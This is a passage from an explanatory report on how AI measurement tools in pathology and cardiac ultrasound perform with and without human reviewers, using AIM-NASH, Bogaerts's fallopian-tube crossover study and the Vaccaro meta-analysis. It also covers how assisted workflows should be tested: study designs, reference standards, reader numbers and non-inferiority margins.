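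That is a worrying drop for such a short period, but the study wasn't randomised. The patients examined without AI after the software became available may have differed from those examined before, and other things may have changed too. It is also unclear whether the doctors had lost a skill. They may have got used to waiting for a mark on the screen, a habit that could fade quickly if the software were taken away.

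*Perineural invasion in solid tumors*, a 2026 review of how cancers spread along nerves, suggests that pathologists who leave routine screening to AI may become worse at finding subtle cases, and so at noticing the software's errors. This effect has not yet been measured in laboratory readers. Counting stained nuclei is a different task from watching a moving video, and the skill may be easier to relearn. But a trainee who has only ever corrected a tool's count has never learned to count unaided. Regular unaided measurement would give trainees that practice, and a laboratory could use the same random second reads that help to detect drift in the tool.

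## Support or replacement: what a human reviewer adds

Human review takes time, and reviewers miss many of a tool's errors, so it is unclear whether every result needs review. Regulators want a person to keep reviewing the results, as do most of the liver specialists in a recent survey. But a good tool is sometimes more accurate alone than with a person checking it, so a laboratory can't assume that review improves the measurement.

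### The case for keeping a reviewer

A measurement tool will often return a result even when the sample is bad. According to PathAI's *Follow-up Qualification List of Issues Response* (2023), written for the European Medicines Agency, AIM-NASH always returns a score if there is tissue on the slide, although it did not score the seven blurred slides mentioned earlier. The pathologist has to decide whether the tissue, stain and scan are good enough, and in a drug trial can ask the laboratory to stain or scan the slide again.

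A reviewer may also notice something the tool does not assess. AIM-NASH scores four features of fatty liver disease, but a pathologist looking at the same biopsy might see signs of a different liver disease. The reviewer may know the patient's history as well. Hormone treatment, for example, can change the appearance of prostate cancer so much that a Gleason score becomes misleading, and a tool that works only from the slide cannot account for the treatment.

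PathAI's main argument for keeping a pathologist is that some samples may be unusual. Its own tests suggested that AIM-NASH alone did as well as a pathologist or better. But PathAI told the agency that a future trial might involve a drug that works in a new way, or a different staining protocol, and that it wanted a pathologist to check quality in such cases.

Someone also has to be accountable for a wrong result. The FDA (2025), which qualified the AIM-NASH tool for use in drug trials that December, states that pathologists are "fully responsible for final interpretation". The European Medicines Agency, which had accepted the tool earlier that year, says it supplements the pathologist's review but does not replace it.

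In *The Asian Pacific Association of the Study of the Liver expert survey* (Elangovan, Akbary and colleagues, 2026), 20 of 23 liver doctors and 12 of 13 pathologists agreed that AI should supplement human review of biopsies in clinical practice and not replace it. The other three doctors were neutral, and the other pathologist strongly disagreed. These were the opinions of hand-picked experts, and only five of the pathologists had used digital pathology or AI to assess liver tissue. The pathologists were also less critical of the usual fibrosis stages than the doctors who receive their reports. Only 4 of the 13 pathologists considered the stages inadequate for tracking change in trials, compared with 21 of the 23 doctors.

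### The case for letting the tool report alone

Human reviewers can bring back the variation that the tool was supposed to remove. The European Medicines Agency's document describes a trial of the liver drug resmetirom in which one pathologist judged that 56% of treated patients had improved by at least two points on the combined score for fat, inflammation and ballooning, while another judged that 42% had. When AIM-NASH rescored the biopsies without a pathologist's review, the figure was 41%. All three sets of scores showed significantly more improvement with the drug than with a placebo, so the tool alone would have led to the same conclusion.

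Review also costs money because it takes skilled staff time. At 40 seconds per check, as in the earlier example, 1,000 cases take about 11 hours. Reviewers sometimes do harm by overruling correct results. A reviewer who approves everything without looking adds no protection, and may falsely reassure people who think that someone has checked.

The case for replacement has some support. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled experiments from many fields and concluded that, judged only on performance, using either the person or the AI alone would have been better on average than combining them. In fertility laboratories, the review *Automation in the IVF laboratory in 2026* comes close to arguing for replacement when it defends unchecked embryo scores as a way to save time.

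In its list of questions to PathAI, the European Medicines Agency noted that AIM-NASH seemed to perform about equally well with or without a pathologist. The agency accepted that a pathologist's involvement had "face value", but asked PathAI to justify it with data. PathAI's reply about new drugs and stains gives a sensible reason for caution, but not the data the agency requested.

### Errors corrected and correct results spoiled

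Review makes results more accurate only if the reviewer corrects more errors than they introduce. If a is the tool's accuracy, c the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and s the share of its correct results that the reviewer changes to wrong ones:

net gain per case = (1 − a) × c − a × s

The table shows what would happen in 1,000 cases if a reviewer corrected 40% of the tool's errors but wrongly changed 2% of its correct results.

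| | Tool 90% accurate | Tool 97% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong results from the tool | 100 | 30 |
| Errors corrected | 40 | 12 |
| Correct results from the tool | 900 | 970 |
| Correct results spoiled | 18 | 19.4 |
| Net change in correct results | +22 | −7.4 |
| Accuracy after review | 92.2% | 96.3% |

The same reviewer improves the weaker tool's results but worsens the better tool's, because a more accurate tool leaves fewer errors to correct and more correct results to change wrongly. Review lowers accuracy once the tool's own accuracy exceeds c / (c + s), where c is the share of errors the reviewer corrects and s is the share of correct results the reviewer makes wrong. For this reviewer, the threshold is 95.2%. With the 90% tool, the 11 hours of checking produce 22 extra correct results, or one every half hour.

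In practice, a better tool may also leave errors that are harder to spot. If this reviewer caught only 20% of errors, review would do harm once the tool's accuracy passed 91%. A reviewer who wrongly changes only 0.5% of correct results and catches 40% of errors would improve any tool that is less than 98.8% accurate. Reviewers can therefore help more by wrongly changing fewer correct results as well as by catching more errors.

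The 2026 lung study by Guo and colleagues suggests that the loss of accuracy can be large when pathologists make the final diagnosis. Its model was right in 97.7% of the assisted readings, but the pathologists who used it were right in only 91.7%, so accepting every answer from the model would have given about 60 more correct diagnoses per 1,000 readings. The pathologists were making their own diagnoses with the model's help, not just checking its answers, so a plain accept-or-reject review might have lost less accuracy.

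### When some mistakes matter more than others

Errors are rarely equally serious, but the calculation so far treats them as if they were. With the 97% tool, the reviewer corrects 12 errors and introduces about 19. Review is still worthwhile if the average error corrected would have done more than 1.6 times as much harm as the average error introduced.

Suppose that missing a cancer is ten times as harmful as raising a false alarm. If the 12 corrections are all cancers that the tool missed and the 19 spoiled results are all false alarms, review prevents 120 units of harm and causes about 19. If the reviewer instead removes 12 false alarms and dismisses 19 real cancers, accuracy after review is the same, 96.3%, but review prevents 12 units of harm and causes about 194.

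Pathologists in Articulate Pro found cancers that the tool had not marked, whereas readers in the French larynx study downgraded cancers that the tool had correctly identified. Laboratories could let a single reviewer add a suspicion of cancer but require a second opinion before anyone removes one that the tool has raised.

For a measurement such as Ki-67, it is less obvious which mistake is worse. An overestimate may lead to unnecessary chemotherapy, and an underestimate may lead to a patient missing chemotherapy that would have helped. Doctors and patients have to judge how serious each mistake would be, because accuracy figures don't measure that.

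### AIM-NASH with and without a pathologist

PathAI's evaluation of AIM-NASH is an unusually good test of what a human reviewer adds, because it compared the tool alone, pathologists alone and pathologists with the tool against the same reference standard. To set that standard, two expert liver pathologists scored each biopsy, and a third settled their disagreements.

In a first study of 607 biopsies, the tool alone agreed with this panel better than individual pathologists did on ballooning (weighted kappa 0.597 against 0.430). Its agreement was slightly lower on steatosis (0.679 against 0.724), though that difference could be due to chance, and marginally higher on inflammation and fibrosis. Iyer and colleagues had also found that the tool agreed with expert consensus about as often as the average pathologist did.

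The main study used about 1,500 biopsies from three drug trials. Eight pathologists scored them by hand, with at least three reading each biopsy. Six others reviewed the tool's scores, with one assigned to each biopsy. The table gives weighted kappas for agreement with the panel, taken from the European Medicines Agency's document. The last column, from PathAI's written response, shows the agreement between the panel and the combined score of several unassisted pathologists. The combined score was the one most of the readers gave, or the middle one if all differed, and the panel's score was combined in the same way.

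| Feature | One pathologist | Tool alone | One pathologist with the tool | Several pathologists combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steatosis | 0.674 | 0.675 | 0.677 | 0.743 |
| Lobular inflammation | 0.297 | 0.416 | 0.419 | 0.443 |
| Ballooning | 0.414 | 0.562 | 0.563 | 0.522 |
| Fibrosis | 0.645 | 0.636 | 0.653 | 0.719 |

The tool clearly helped with ballooning. It also appears to have helped with inflammation, but its kappa for that feature was almost the same as in the first study (0.416 and 0.412). The individual pathologists' kappa fell from 0.402 to 0.297, so the tool led because they agreed less with the panel. PathAI attributes the change to a larger and more varied set of biopsies. For steatosis and fibrosis, the tool and the individual pathologists performed about equally well.

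Adding a pathologist to the tool made almost no difference to agreement. Kappa rose by 0.001 to 0.003 for three of the features and by 0.017 for fibrosis. Some of the fibrosis gain may reflect which slides the two groups scored, because leaving out difficult slides can raise agreement without improving any score. At least 23 biopsies had a fibrosis stage from both the panel and the tool but none from the assisted pathologist.

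### A review that could change very little

The study's rules explain much of this result. *Analytical and Clinical Validation of AIM-NASH*, by Pulaski, Harrison and colleagues, reports that reviewers could record a disagreement of one point but could change a score only if they thought it was wrong by two points or more. They disagreed by one point in 15% to 22% of cases, depending on the feature. They disagreed by two points in only 0.27% of cases for steatosis and 1.83% for fibrosis, or roughly 4 and 26 biopsies. The tool's score therefore stood in at least 98% of cases, so assisted pathologists were bound to perform much like the tool alone.

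The assisted pathologists also agreed with one another almost perfectly. On the 79 biopsies that more than one of them reviewed, pairwise kappas ranged from 0.91 to 1. For pathologists who scored by hand, they ranged from slightly below zero to 0.74. The rule produced most of that improvement by keeping small differences of opinion out of the final score.

One-point differences can decide a patient's outcome in a trial. Ballooning is graded from 0 to 2, so any disagreement with a score of 1 is a one-point difference, which the reviewer could not change. Trials count the disease as resolved only if there is no ballooning and little or no inflammation. If the tool scored ballooning as 1 and the pathologist saw none, the tool's score stood and the disease could not count as resolved.

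Fibrosis raises a similar problem. Many trials recruit patients at stage 2 or 3. AIM-NASH identified a larger share of the patients whom the panel placed at those stages than individual pathologists did, by 9.3 percentage points, but it correctly excluded a smaller share of the others, by 8.6 points. If the tool gives stage 2 to a patient who has stage 1, the reviewer can object but can't correct the score.

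The restriction has a reasonable purpose, which the European Medicines Agency's document describes as reducing individual bias and inconsistency. On inflammation, individual pathologists agreed with the panel much less than the tool did, so free editing might well have worsened more scores than it improved. Comparing the panel's scores with the reviewer's and the tool's in the recorded one-point disagreements could test this. Without that comparison, the results show that a pathologist adds little to accuracy when the rules prevent most changes, but not what a pathologist with full authority would add.

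The pathologist still does useful work under these rules by checking the sample and looking for other disease. If they reject a score, a second pathologist reviews the biopsy, and if the two can't agree, the first pathologist's score is final. The agency calls the number of rejections to date negligible. It advises drug companies to check whether a drug's apparent effect depends on whether they use the tool's or the pathologists' scores for the rejected slides. But it is awkward to call pathologists fully responsible for the interpretation while not letting them change a score by one point, which could decide whether a patient enters a trial.

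### One pathologist in place of three

Many liver trials use a panel of two or three readers, which the European Medicines Agency expects a single pathologist assisted by AIM-NASH to replace. The agency therefore considered agreement with the panel more relevant than whether the tool outperformed an individual pathologist.

Several pathologists combined agreed with the panel better than one pathologist using AIM-NASH did on steatosis, inflammation and fibrosis, and worse only on ballooning. All the differences were within the margin of 0.1 that PathAI had set in advance, so the study met its target. Combining human readers also raised the kappa for inflammation from 0.297 to 0.443, slightly more than the tool did. Extra pathologists can therefore provide much of the benefit of AIM-NASH, but this takes more expert time.

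This makes "support" and "replacement" less distinct than they sound. A company that employs one reviewer instead of three has replaced most of its human readers, even though a person still signs every result.

### AI in place of the sonographer

The 2023 trial *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment* tested replacement at an earlier step, using heart ultrasound recordings from a medical centre in Los Angeles. The researchers screened 3,769 examinations, excluded 274 for poor image quality, and randomly assigned the remaining 3,495 to a first measurement of ejection fraction by AI or by one of 25 sonographers. One of ten cardiologists then saw the recording with the first measurement and decided the final value. The cardiologists did not know whether the first measurement came from a person or software, and could not reliably guess.

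| | AI measured first | Sonographer measured first |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 1,740 | 1,755 |
| Cardiologist changed the value by more than 5 points | 16.8% | 27.2% |
| Average difference between first and final values | 2.8 points | 3.8 points |
| Cardiologist's change moved the value across 35% | 1.3% | 3.1% |
| Average difference between the final value and an earlier cardiologist's | 6.3 points | 7.2 points |
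| Median time for the first measurement | – | 119 seconds |
| Median time for the cardiologist | 54 seconds | 64 seconds |

The difference in corrections, 10.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7.7 to 13.2), was much too large to be due to chance. Because the cardiologists were blinded, they couldn't favour or distrust a measurement for coming from AI. The AI also saved the sonographer two minutes of measuring and the cardiologist about ten seconds of work.

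Fewer corrections don't necessarily mean greater accuracy. The trial judged the first measurement against the final one, which came from a cardiologist who had already seen the first. Anchoring would have pulled the final value towards the first in both groups. The comparison with an earlier cardiologist's reading is more independent, and it showed an advantage for AI of only about one point. Even with AI, two cardiologists' values for the same examination differed by more than six points on average.

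Critics of the trial have also questioned how closely it resembled ordinary work. The sonographers measured stored recordings, whereas in practice they often measure images they have just taken. They used a single view of the heart in 64% of examinations, although two views give a better estimate of volume. The trial excluded poor images, which left out the patients in whom AI might have failed or been especially useful. The published results included little detail on hearts that pump weakly or move unevenly, which are harder to measure.

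The trial supports using AI to replace the first reader, but it did not test replacing the final one, because a cardiologist reviewed every AI measurement. The cardiologists changed about one in six measurements by more than five points. Their review was valuable if those changes were mostly improvements, but it achieved little if they mostly reflected ordinary variation between cardiologists. Neither the number of changes nor the time the cardiologists spent is enough to tell which was the case.

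### When a person and a tool do better together

The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues helps to explain why human review works in some settings and fails in others. They collected 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed each difference as Hedges' g, a measure in standard deviations, so that results from different tasks can be compared.

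People with AI did considerably better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). A study that compares assisted readers only with unassisted ones can therefore report a clear success even when the tool would have done better by itself, as it did in the Swiss and Toronto counting studies.

The results depended heavily on who was better to start with. Where people were more accurate than the AI, adding it improved on both (g = 0.46). Where the AI was more accurate, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). One set of experiments used AI that was 73% accurate on two tasks:

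| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

With the birds, people must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 AI errors to reach 90%. With the hotel reviews, they introduced more errors than they corrected. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that only people who are good at a task can tell when to trust the AI. In the formula, a skilled reviewer has a high c and a low s.

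These averages may not apply to a laboratory. Many of the participants were not medical professionals, the results varied widely between experiments, and all the studies are now more than three years old. The experiments also measured only performance on the set task, which did not include rejecting a bad sample or noticing another disease. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend giving people and AI the parts of a task that each does best, and do not conclude that the two should work separately. Only three of the experiments used a fixed division of this kind, and their average gain (g = 0.22) could be due to chance.

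The AIM-NASH rules come close to such a division, because the pathologist judges the sample and looks for other disease while the tool does nearly all the scoring. This suits inflammation and ballooning, where the tool agreed with the panel more closely than individual pathologists did. The case is weaker for steatosis and fibrosis, where neither had a clear advantage.

### Reviewing only some of the measurements

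A laboratory can choose to review only some measurements. Suppose a tool is 95.2% accurate overall, the accuracy at which the reviewer in the earlier example makes no difference. It flags 200 of 1,000 results as uncertain, and is right in 80% of those and 99% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Wrong results from the tool | 40 | 8 | 48 |
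| Errors corrected | 16 | 3.2 | 19.2 |
| Correct results spoiled | 3.2 | 15.8 | 19.0 |
| Net change in correct results | +12.8 | −12.6 | +0.2 |

Reviewing every result barely increases the number of correct results, because the errors reviewers introduce in easy cases cancel out the ones they correct in difficult cases. Reviewing only the flagged results takes a fifth of the work and gives about 13 more correct results. Even if the reviewer caught only 20% of the flagged errors because they were hard to spot, there would still be a net gain of about five correct results. The benefit disappears if the flags are poor, as some of the French larynx tool's were.

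For many years, cervical screening laboratories have used the FocalPoint system to label some slides as needing no further review. Skipping review of these slides saves staff time, but a small number of abnormalities are missed. This trade-off is easier to defend where women return for regular screening than where a single biopsy decides the treatment.

Releasing 800 measurements without review also means that nobody checks the samples for poor quality or unexpected disease, unless someone does so separately. Looking at each slide for ten seconds would take just over two hours in total, compared with nearly nine hours to check all 800 measurements. The reviewer would not change the scores, so could not make them less accurate. But ten seconds may be long enough to spot a faded stain or a folded section and too short to recognise a second disease.

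## How to test an assisted workflow

Because reviewers can both correct and spoil a tool's results, its accuracy alone doesn't predict the accuracy of a reader who uses it.

### Why the tool's own accuracy is not enough

Saraf, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool*, tested a prostate biopsy tool from the Singapore company Qritive on 150 slides from India. Two urological pathologists set the reference standard. The tool found all 109 cancers and wrongly marked 3 of the 41 benign slides. Eleven pathologists read the same slides without the tool, and their majority verdict missed 2 cancers and wrongly called 2 benign slides malignant.

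The tool was less accurate at grading. It gave the correct Grade Group for 57 of the 109 cancers, a higher one for 47 and a lower one for 5. It put 19 of the 24 Group 2 cancers in Group 3 or above. A change of this kind ruled out active surveillance for one Articulate Pro patient. The published kappa of 0.53 makes the grading look better than it was because it includes the benign slides, most of which the tool got right. The paper's counts give a kappa of about 0.33 for the cancers alone.

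If pathologists corrected every inflated grade, the tool would help them find small cancers and do no harm. If they accepted the grades, many patients might get treatment they didn't need. The study can't show which would happen because it had no group of readers who used the tool, as Saraf and colleagues acknowledge.

Other studies did include assisted readers, whose results were sometimes better than the tool's and sometimes worse. The figures in this table can be compared only within a row.

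| Task and measure | Readers alone | Tool alone | Readers with tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larynx biopsies, weighted kappa | 0.675 | 0.675 | 0.73 |
| Gleason grading, weighted kappa | 0.733 | 0.748 | 0.786 |
| Lymph nodes, correlation with the reference | 0.950 to 0.959 | 0.899 | 0.980 to 0.986 |
| Lung pathology, accuracy | 83.2% | 97.7% | 91.7% |

The larynx figures are from Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues, and the lung figures are from Guo and colleagues. The Gleason study is *Artificial intelligence assistance significantly improves Gleason grading of prostate biopsies by pathologists* (2020). In the lymph node study, *Deep neural network trained on gigapixel images improves lymph node metastasis detection* (2022), three pathologists improved with a tool that was less accurate than they were. However, they used it only to re-examine 48 images on which pathologists had disagreed. Nobody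 re-examined those images without the tool, so the second look itself may explain part of the gain.

### Study designs

| Design | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Tool alone against a reference standard | Whether the tool is accurate enough to be worth testing with readers | How readers will use it |
| Crossover, in which several readers read the same cases with and without the tool | The tool's effect on accuracy, agreement and reading time | Behaviour in routine work, or effects on treatment |
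| Before and after deployment | Tests ordered, turnaround and problems in real use | Whether the tool caused the change |
| Randomisation by case or working day | The tool's effect in real use | Accuracy, unless someone checks the results independently |
| Randomised trial with patient outcomes | Whether patients do better | Why they do better, unless the trial also records the steps in between |

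In a multi-reader, multi-case crossover, each reader serves as their own comparison, so differences in skill largely cancel out. The main threats are memory and practice. A washout period, usually a few weeks between the two readings, gives readers time to forget the cases. Suppose practice raises readers' scores by four points in the second session. If they all work without the tool first, those four points look like a benefit of the tool. If half of the assisted readings take place in each session, practice adds two points to both averages and doesn't bias the comparison.

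In a before-and-after study such as Articulate Pro, other changes can look like an effect of the tool. Randomising each case removes most of that problem. But a reader who switches between assisted and unassisted cases all day may apply what they learn from the tool to the unassisted ones, which would make its effect look smaller. Randomising whole working days, as the Tokyo ultrasound trial did, avoids switching within a day and lets researchers measure fatigue and daily throughput, but the trial needs many days.

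Trials with patient outcomes are practical when the outcome comes soon and the tool affects every patient, as in embryo selection. They are much harder when the tool changes few decisions. In Articulate Pro, second reading made a change that could have affected treatment in 1.3% of cases. Suppose 10% of patients would have a bad outcome without these changes, and one in five changes prevents one. The rate would fall to 9.74%, and a trial would need roughly 200,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For most measurement tools, researchers will have to rely on earlier effects, such as those on accuracy and treatment decisions.

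### A crossover study of fallopian tubes

*Assessing the impact of deep-learning assistance on the histopathological diagnosis* (Bogaerts, Steenbeek and colleagues, 2024) is a well-designed crossover study. Its readers looked for serous tubal intraepithelial carcinoma (STIC) or a milder lesion. STIC is a tiny lesion in the fallopian tube that can develop into the most common serious type of ovarian cancer. Pathologists rarely see either lesion, and both are easy to miss.

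The 26 readers came from 11 countries and included 14 gynaecological pathologists, 5 other pathologists and 7 in training. Each read the same 100 slides twice, at least four weeks apart, for a total of 5,200 readings. Thirty of the slides contained a lesion. The researchers divided the slides into blocks of 10 or 15 and switched the tool on for some blocks and off for others. They reversed this in the second session, and randomly assigned readers to one of the two orders. When the tool was on, it drew a black box around each suspicious area and displayed the number of boxes, even when it was zero.

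| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Median sensitivity (share of lesions found) | 82% | 93% |
| Specificity (share of normal slides called normal) | 92% | 97% |
| Kappa between readers | 0.506 | 0.725 |
| Median reading time per slide | 156 s | 114 s |
| Readings that reported a lesion | 775 | 791 |
| Requests for immunohistochemistry | 683 | 669 |

After adjustment, readers were 44 seconds (32%) faster with the tool. All 26 readers were faster on average. With the tool, 22 found more lesions and the other four found the same number. Readers were also 41 seconds faster on normal slides, which matters because nearly all slides in routine work are normal.

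The number of requests for extra stains hardly changed, but readers probably targeted them better. The sensitivity and specificity figures imply that correct reports of a lesion rose from about 640 to 725 while false alarms fell by roughly half, so the total number of lesion reports stayed nearly the same.

The share of slides with a lesion was far higher in the study than in practice. Lesions of this kind are found without cancer in about 0.1% of women at normal risk and in up to 3% of those at high risk. If the study's accuracy held for 1,000 slides of which 30 had a lesion, unassisted readers would find about 25 lesions and report 78 false positives. Assisted readers would find 28 lesions and report 29 false positives. Accuracy might differ in practice, though, because people search differently when they expect to find something on every third slide.

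The published results don't separate the slides the tool got right from those it got wrong, so they can't show how often it misled readers. The timing also runs only from opening a slide to answering the first question, and readers were told not to take breaks.

A newer crossover study found smaller savings. The Digital Pathology Association's *AI-assisted skin pathology diagnosis* (2026) summarises a study of Primaa's Cleo Skin tool, in which 16 pathologists read 313 slides with a washout of at least three weeks. The median time to classify a lesion fell from 36 to 33 seconds, and the time to find dividing cells fell from 54 to 41 seconds. Requests for immunohistochemistry fell from an average of 217 slides per pathologist to 182. The summary concludes that the tool reduces the burden "without compromising diagnostic performance", but gives no accuracy figures.

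Saraf and colleagues suggest adding a third condition, in which readers see where the tool found cancer but not its suggested grade. Comparing all three would show whether seeing the grade helps readers or mostly leads them to repeat the tool's mistakes.

### Choosing the reference standard

An expert panel is the usual choice for grades and counts because there is often nothing better, but experts disagree. In the fallopian-tube study, five members of a panel of 15 specialists judged each image. They agreed well on whether tissue was abnormal (median kappa 0.86) but only moderately on the exact diagnosis (0.53), so Bogaerts and colleagues sensibly asked readers only whether tissue was abnormal. But the panel covered just 21 of the 100 slides. One specialist and one pathologist in training checked the other 79, including all the normal ones.

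A panel can also favour the tool. The developers had trained the tool on the same panel's labels, so it had probably learned some of the panel's habits. Readers who followed the tool would then agree more closely with the panel, even where other experts might have disagreed with it.

An independent assay avoids this problem. CONFIDENT-B used immunohistochemistry to find metastases that readers had missed, and magnetic resonance imaging can check an ejection fraction from ultrasound. The laboratory needs to run the assay on negative cases too, because staining only the slides that somebody found suspicious will not reveal lesions that everyone overlooked. Assays also have errors, and no assay can determine some measurements, such as the Gleason grade.

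Patient outcomes come closest to what matters, but they take time to observe and treatment alters them. If a tool correctly gives a tumour a high grade and the cancer never returns after surgery, the good outcome doesn't mean the grade was wrong. Many other things also affect outcomes, so a more accurate measurement may improve predictions only slightly.

### When the tool helped to make the reference

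Accuracy looks better than it is if the reference diagnosis comes from a reader who used the tool. Suppose 100 of 1,000 biopsies contain cancer. The tool marks 85 of the cancers and 20 benign biopsies. The reader accepts all 85, finds 5 of the 15 cancers the tool missed, and wrongly accepts 8 of the 20 false alarms. The final reports list 98 biopsies as cancer.

| | Against the truth | Against the assisted reports |
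|---|---|---|
| Tool's sensitivity | 85% | 95% |
| Tool's false alarms | 20 | 12 |
| Assisted reader's sensitivity | 90% | 100% |
| Assisted reader's false alarms | 8 | 0 |

The ten cancers that both missed are left out of the calculation, and the eight false alarms that both accepted count as cancers. An independent reader would score badly against this standard, because any of those ten cancers they found would count as a false alarm.

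In the Bern breast cancer study, for example, Solass and colleagues found no case in which the assisted classification disagreed with the readers' consensus, but that consensus came from the same assisted round. Across the four proteins, the tool's classifications disagreed 26 times with the original hospital reports, which did not depend on the tool.

To avoid the problem, the people who set the reference should not see the tool's output or the study readers' answers. They also should not be study readers, a rule that Bogaerts and colleagues followed.

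### Why the number of readers matters

A study with 26 readers and 100 slides has thousands of readings, but they are not thousands of independent pieces of evidence. One reader may be careless on every slide, and one slide may confuse every reader. If the gain from a tool varies from reader to reader and from case to case, the uncertainty in the average gain is roughly:

variance of average gain = (variance between readers) / R + (variance between cases) / C + (remaining variance) / (R × C)

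Here R is the number of readers and C the number of cases. If the gain varies between readers with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, that variation alone gives the average gain across three readers a standard error of 5.8 points, however many slides they read. With 26 readers, the standard error falls to 2.0 points.

Two studies found almost the same gain, but only one reported a statistically significant improvement. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a 2026 review, describes three pathologists who looked for breast cancer in 167 lymph node slides. Their average sensitivity rose from 81.2% to 93.2% with a tool, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.09). In the fallopian-tube study, a rise from 82% to 93% came with a significant improvement in accuracy (p < 0.01).

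*Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* sets out a standard model that treats both readers and cases as random samples from larger populations, which is necessary for the conclusions to apply to other readers and cases. An analysis that ignores which findings share a reader or a case usually makes results look more certain than they are. The 2025 commentary *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists* criticises a study in which 11 radiologists generated more than 16,000 findings from about 50 cases. The researchers used a test that assumes every finding is independent, so they probably overstated the statistical significance.

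Even the fallopian-tube analysis, which included both readers and images, treated the images as nested within readers, as though each person had read a separate set. This doesn't fully account for slides that were hard for everyone, so the confidence intervals may be too narrow. The 11-point gain in sensitivity was also measured on only 30 slides with lesions, so it amounts to about three more lesions per reader.

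Randomising by day creates a similar problem. The Tokyo trial included 585 patients but randomised only 38 days, and patients examined on the same day had the same sonographer and were affected by that sonographer's fatigue. If 5% of the variation in examination time came from differences between days, the 585 examinations would provide about as much information as 340 independent ones.

### How much worse is acceptable

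Sometimes a tool only needs to be about as good as current practice, because it saves time or gives more consistent results. A non-inferiority study, like the embryo trial, tests this against a margin chosen in advance. For AIM-NASH, PathAI used a margin of 0.1 in weighted kappa. It subtracted the pathologists' kappa with the expert panel from the tool's:

difference = kappa (tool, panel) − kappa (individual pathologists, panel)

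The tool passes if the whole 95% confidence interval lies above −0.1, and is superior if the interval lies above zero. The European Medicines Agency's document gives these results for the tool alone in the first study of 607 biopsies:

| Feature | Difference | 95% confidence interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steatosis | −0.045 | −0.095 to 0.006 | Non-inferior, narrowly |
| Lobular inflammation | 0.010 | −0.063 to 0.104 | Non-inferior |
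| Ballooning | 0.168 | 0.098 to 0.252 | Superior |
| Fibrosis | 0.024 | −0.023 to 0.088 | Non-inferior |

Pulaski and colleagues obtained a more precise estimate in their larger main study of 1,481 cases. For steatosis, the difference between assisted and unassisted pathologists was 0.01, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.04.

PathAI gave two reasons for choosing 0.1. Researchers often describe kappas in bands of 0.2, such as "moderate" for 0.4 to 0.6, and 0.1 is half a band. PathAI had also compared three expert pathologists in pairs, and the gap between the highest and lowest kappa was 0.10 for fibrosis, 0.08 for inflammation, 0.15 for ballooning and 0.18 for steatosis. The agency accepted this reasoning.

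Neither reason is based on how many patients a loss of 0.1 would affect. The bands are a convention, and the spread between experts is part of the problem the tool is meant to solve. The margin is also more lenient where agreement is poor. It is about a seventh of the pathologists' kappa of 0.724 for steatosis, but a quarter of their kappa of 0.402 for inflammation. A poor reference standard makes the test even easier to pass, because random errors in the reference tend to lower both kappas and shrink the difference between them.

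A workflow can pass overall but fail in one group. For biopsies from FALCON 1, one of the three drug trials, the difference for steatosis was −0.104, with an interval from −0.178 to −0.022. The study was too small for firm conclusions about single trials, but a company planning a similar trial would want to know about this result. The agency also notes that kappa doesn't show whether errors lean in one direction. Showing that requires separate rates of overscoring and underscoring.

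### What to measure

In 1991 Dennis Fryback and John Thornbury proposed a six-level scale for judging medical imaging. The scale also suits measurement tools. Success at one level doesn't guarantee success at the next. The table places a minimum set of six outcomes on the scale and adds patient outcomes at level 5.

| Level | Outcomes for an assisted workflow |
|---|---|
| 1. Technical performance | Agreement between readers, and between repeated measurements |
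| 2. Diagnostic accuracy | Accuracy near cut-offs; results when the tool is wrong |
| 3. Effect on the reader's thinking | Further tests ordered; diagnoses changed after seeing the tool's result |
| 4. Effect on treatment | Changes in treatment |
| 5. Patient outcomes | Survival, complications, live births |
| 6. Benefit to society | Reading time and other costs, weighed against benefits to patients |

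Agreement belongs at the lowest level because readers can agree on a wrong number, so researchers should report the average signed error with it.

A test should report accuracy near a cut-off separately, and include enough samples close to the cut-off to make that figure meaningful. Pulaski and colleagues reported trial decisions as well as individual scores. Assisted pathologists agreed with the panel on whether a biopsy counted as resolved disease with a kappa of 0.54, compared with 0.37 for unassisted pathologists. The gain was much smaller on whether fibrosis was at stage 2 or 3, from 0.53 to 0.57.

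When the tool is wrong, a study should count how often readers corrected it and how often they abandoned their own correct answer. Saraf and colleagues recommend recording every diagnosis that a reader changes after seeing the tool's result, and whether the change was right. This requires an unassisted answer for each case, which crossover and second-read studies provide. Very accurate tools make few errors, so researchers may need to add difficult cases and report them separately.

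Reading time should include cases where the tool fails. Suppose a measurement takes 100 seconds by hand and 60 with the tool, but the tool fails in 5% of cases, and each failure takes three minutes of retrying before the reader measures by hand. The average is then (0.95 × 60) + (0.05 × 280) = 71 seconds, so the saving falls from 40 seconds to 29. Processing time is separate from reading time. Qritive's tool needs up to a minute per slide, or 12 to 18 minutes for a typical prostate case, but this doesn't delay anyone if it finishes before the pathologist opens the case.

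The number of further tests can rise or fall for good or bad reasons. Ordering fewer stains saves money if the extra ones were unnecessary, but it may mean missed cancers if the tool has made readers overconfident. The count is therefore hard to interpret without an accuracy figure. Changes in treatment are rarer, and the doctors who treat the patients need to review them, as in Articulate Pro.

### A registered trial in China

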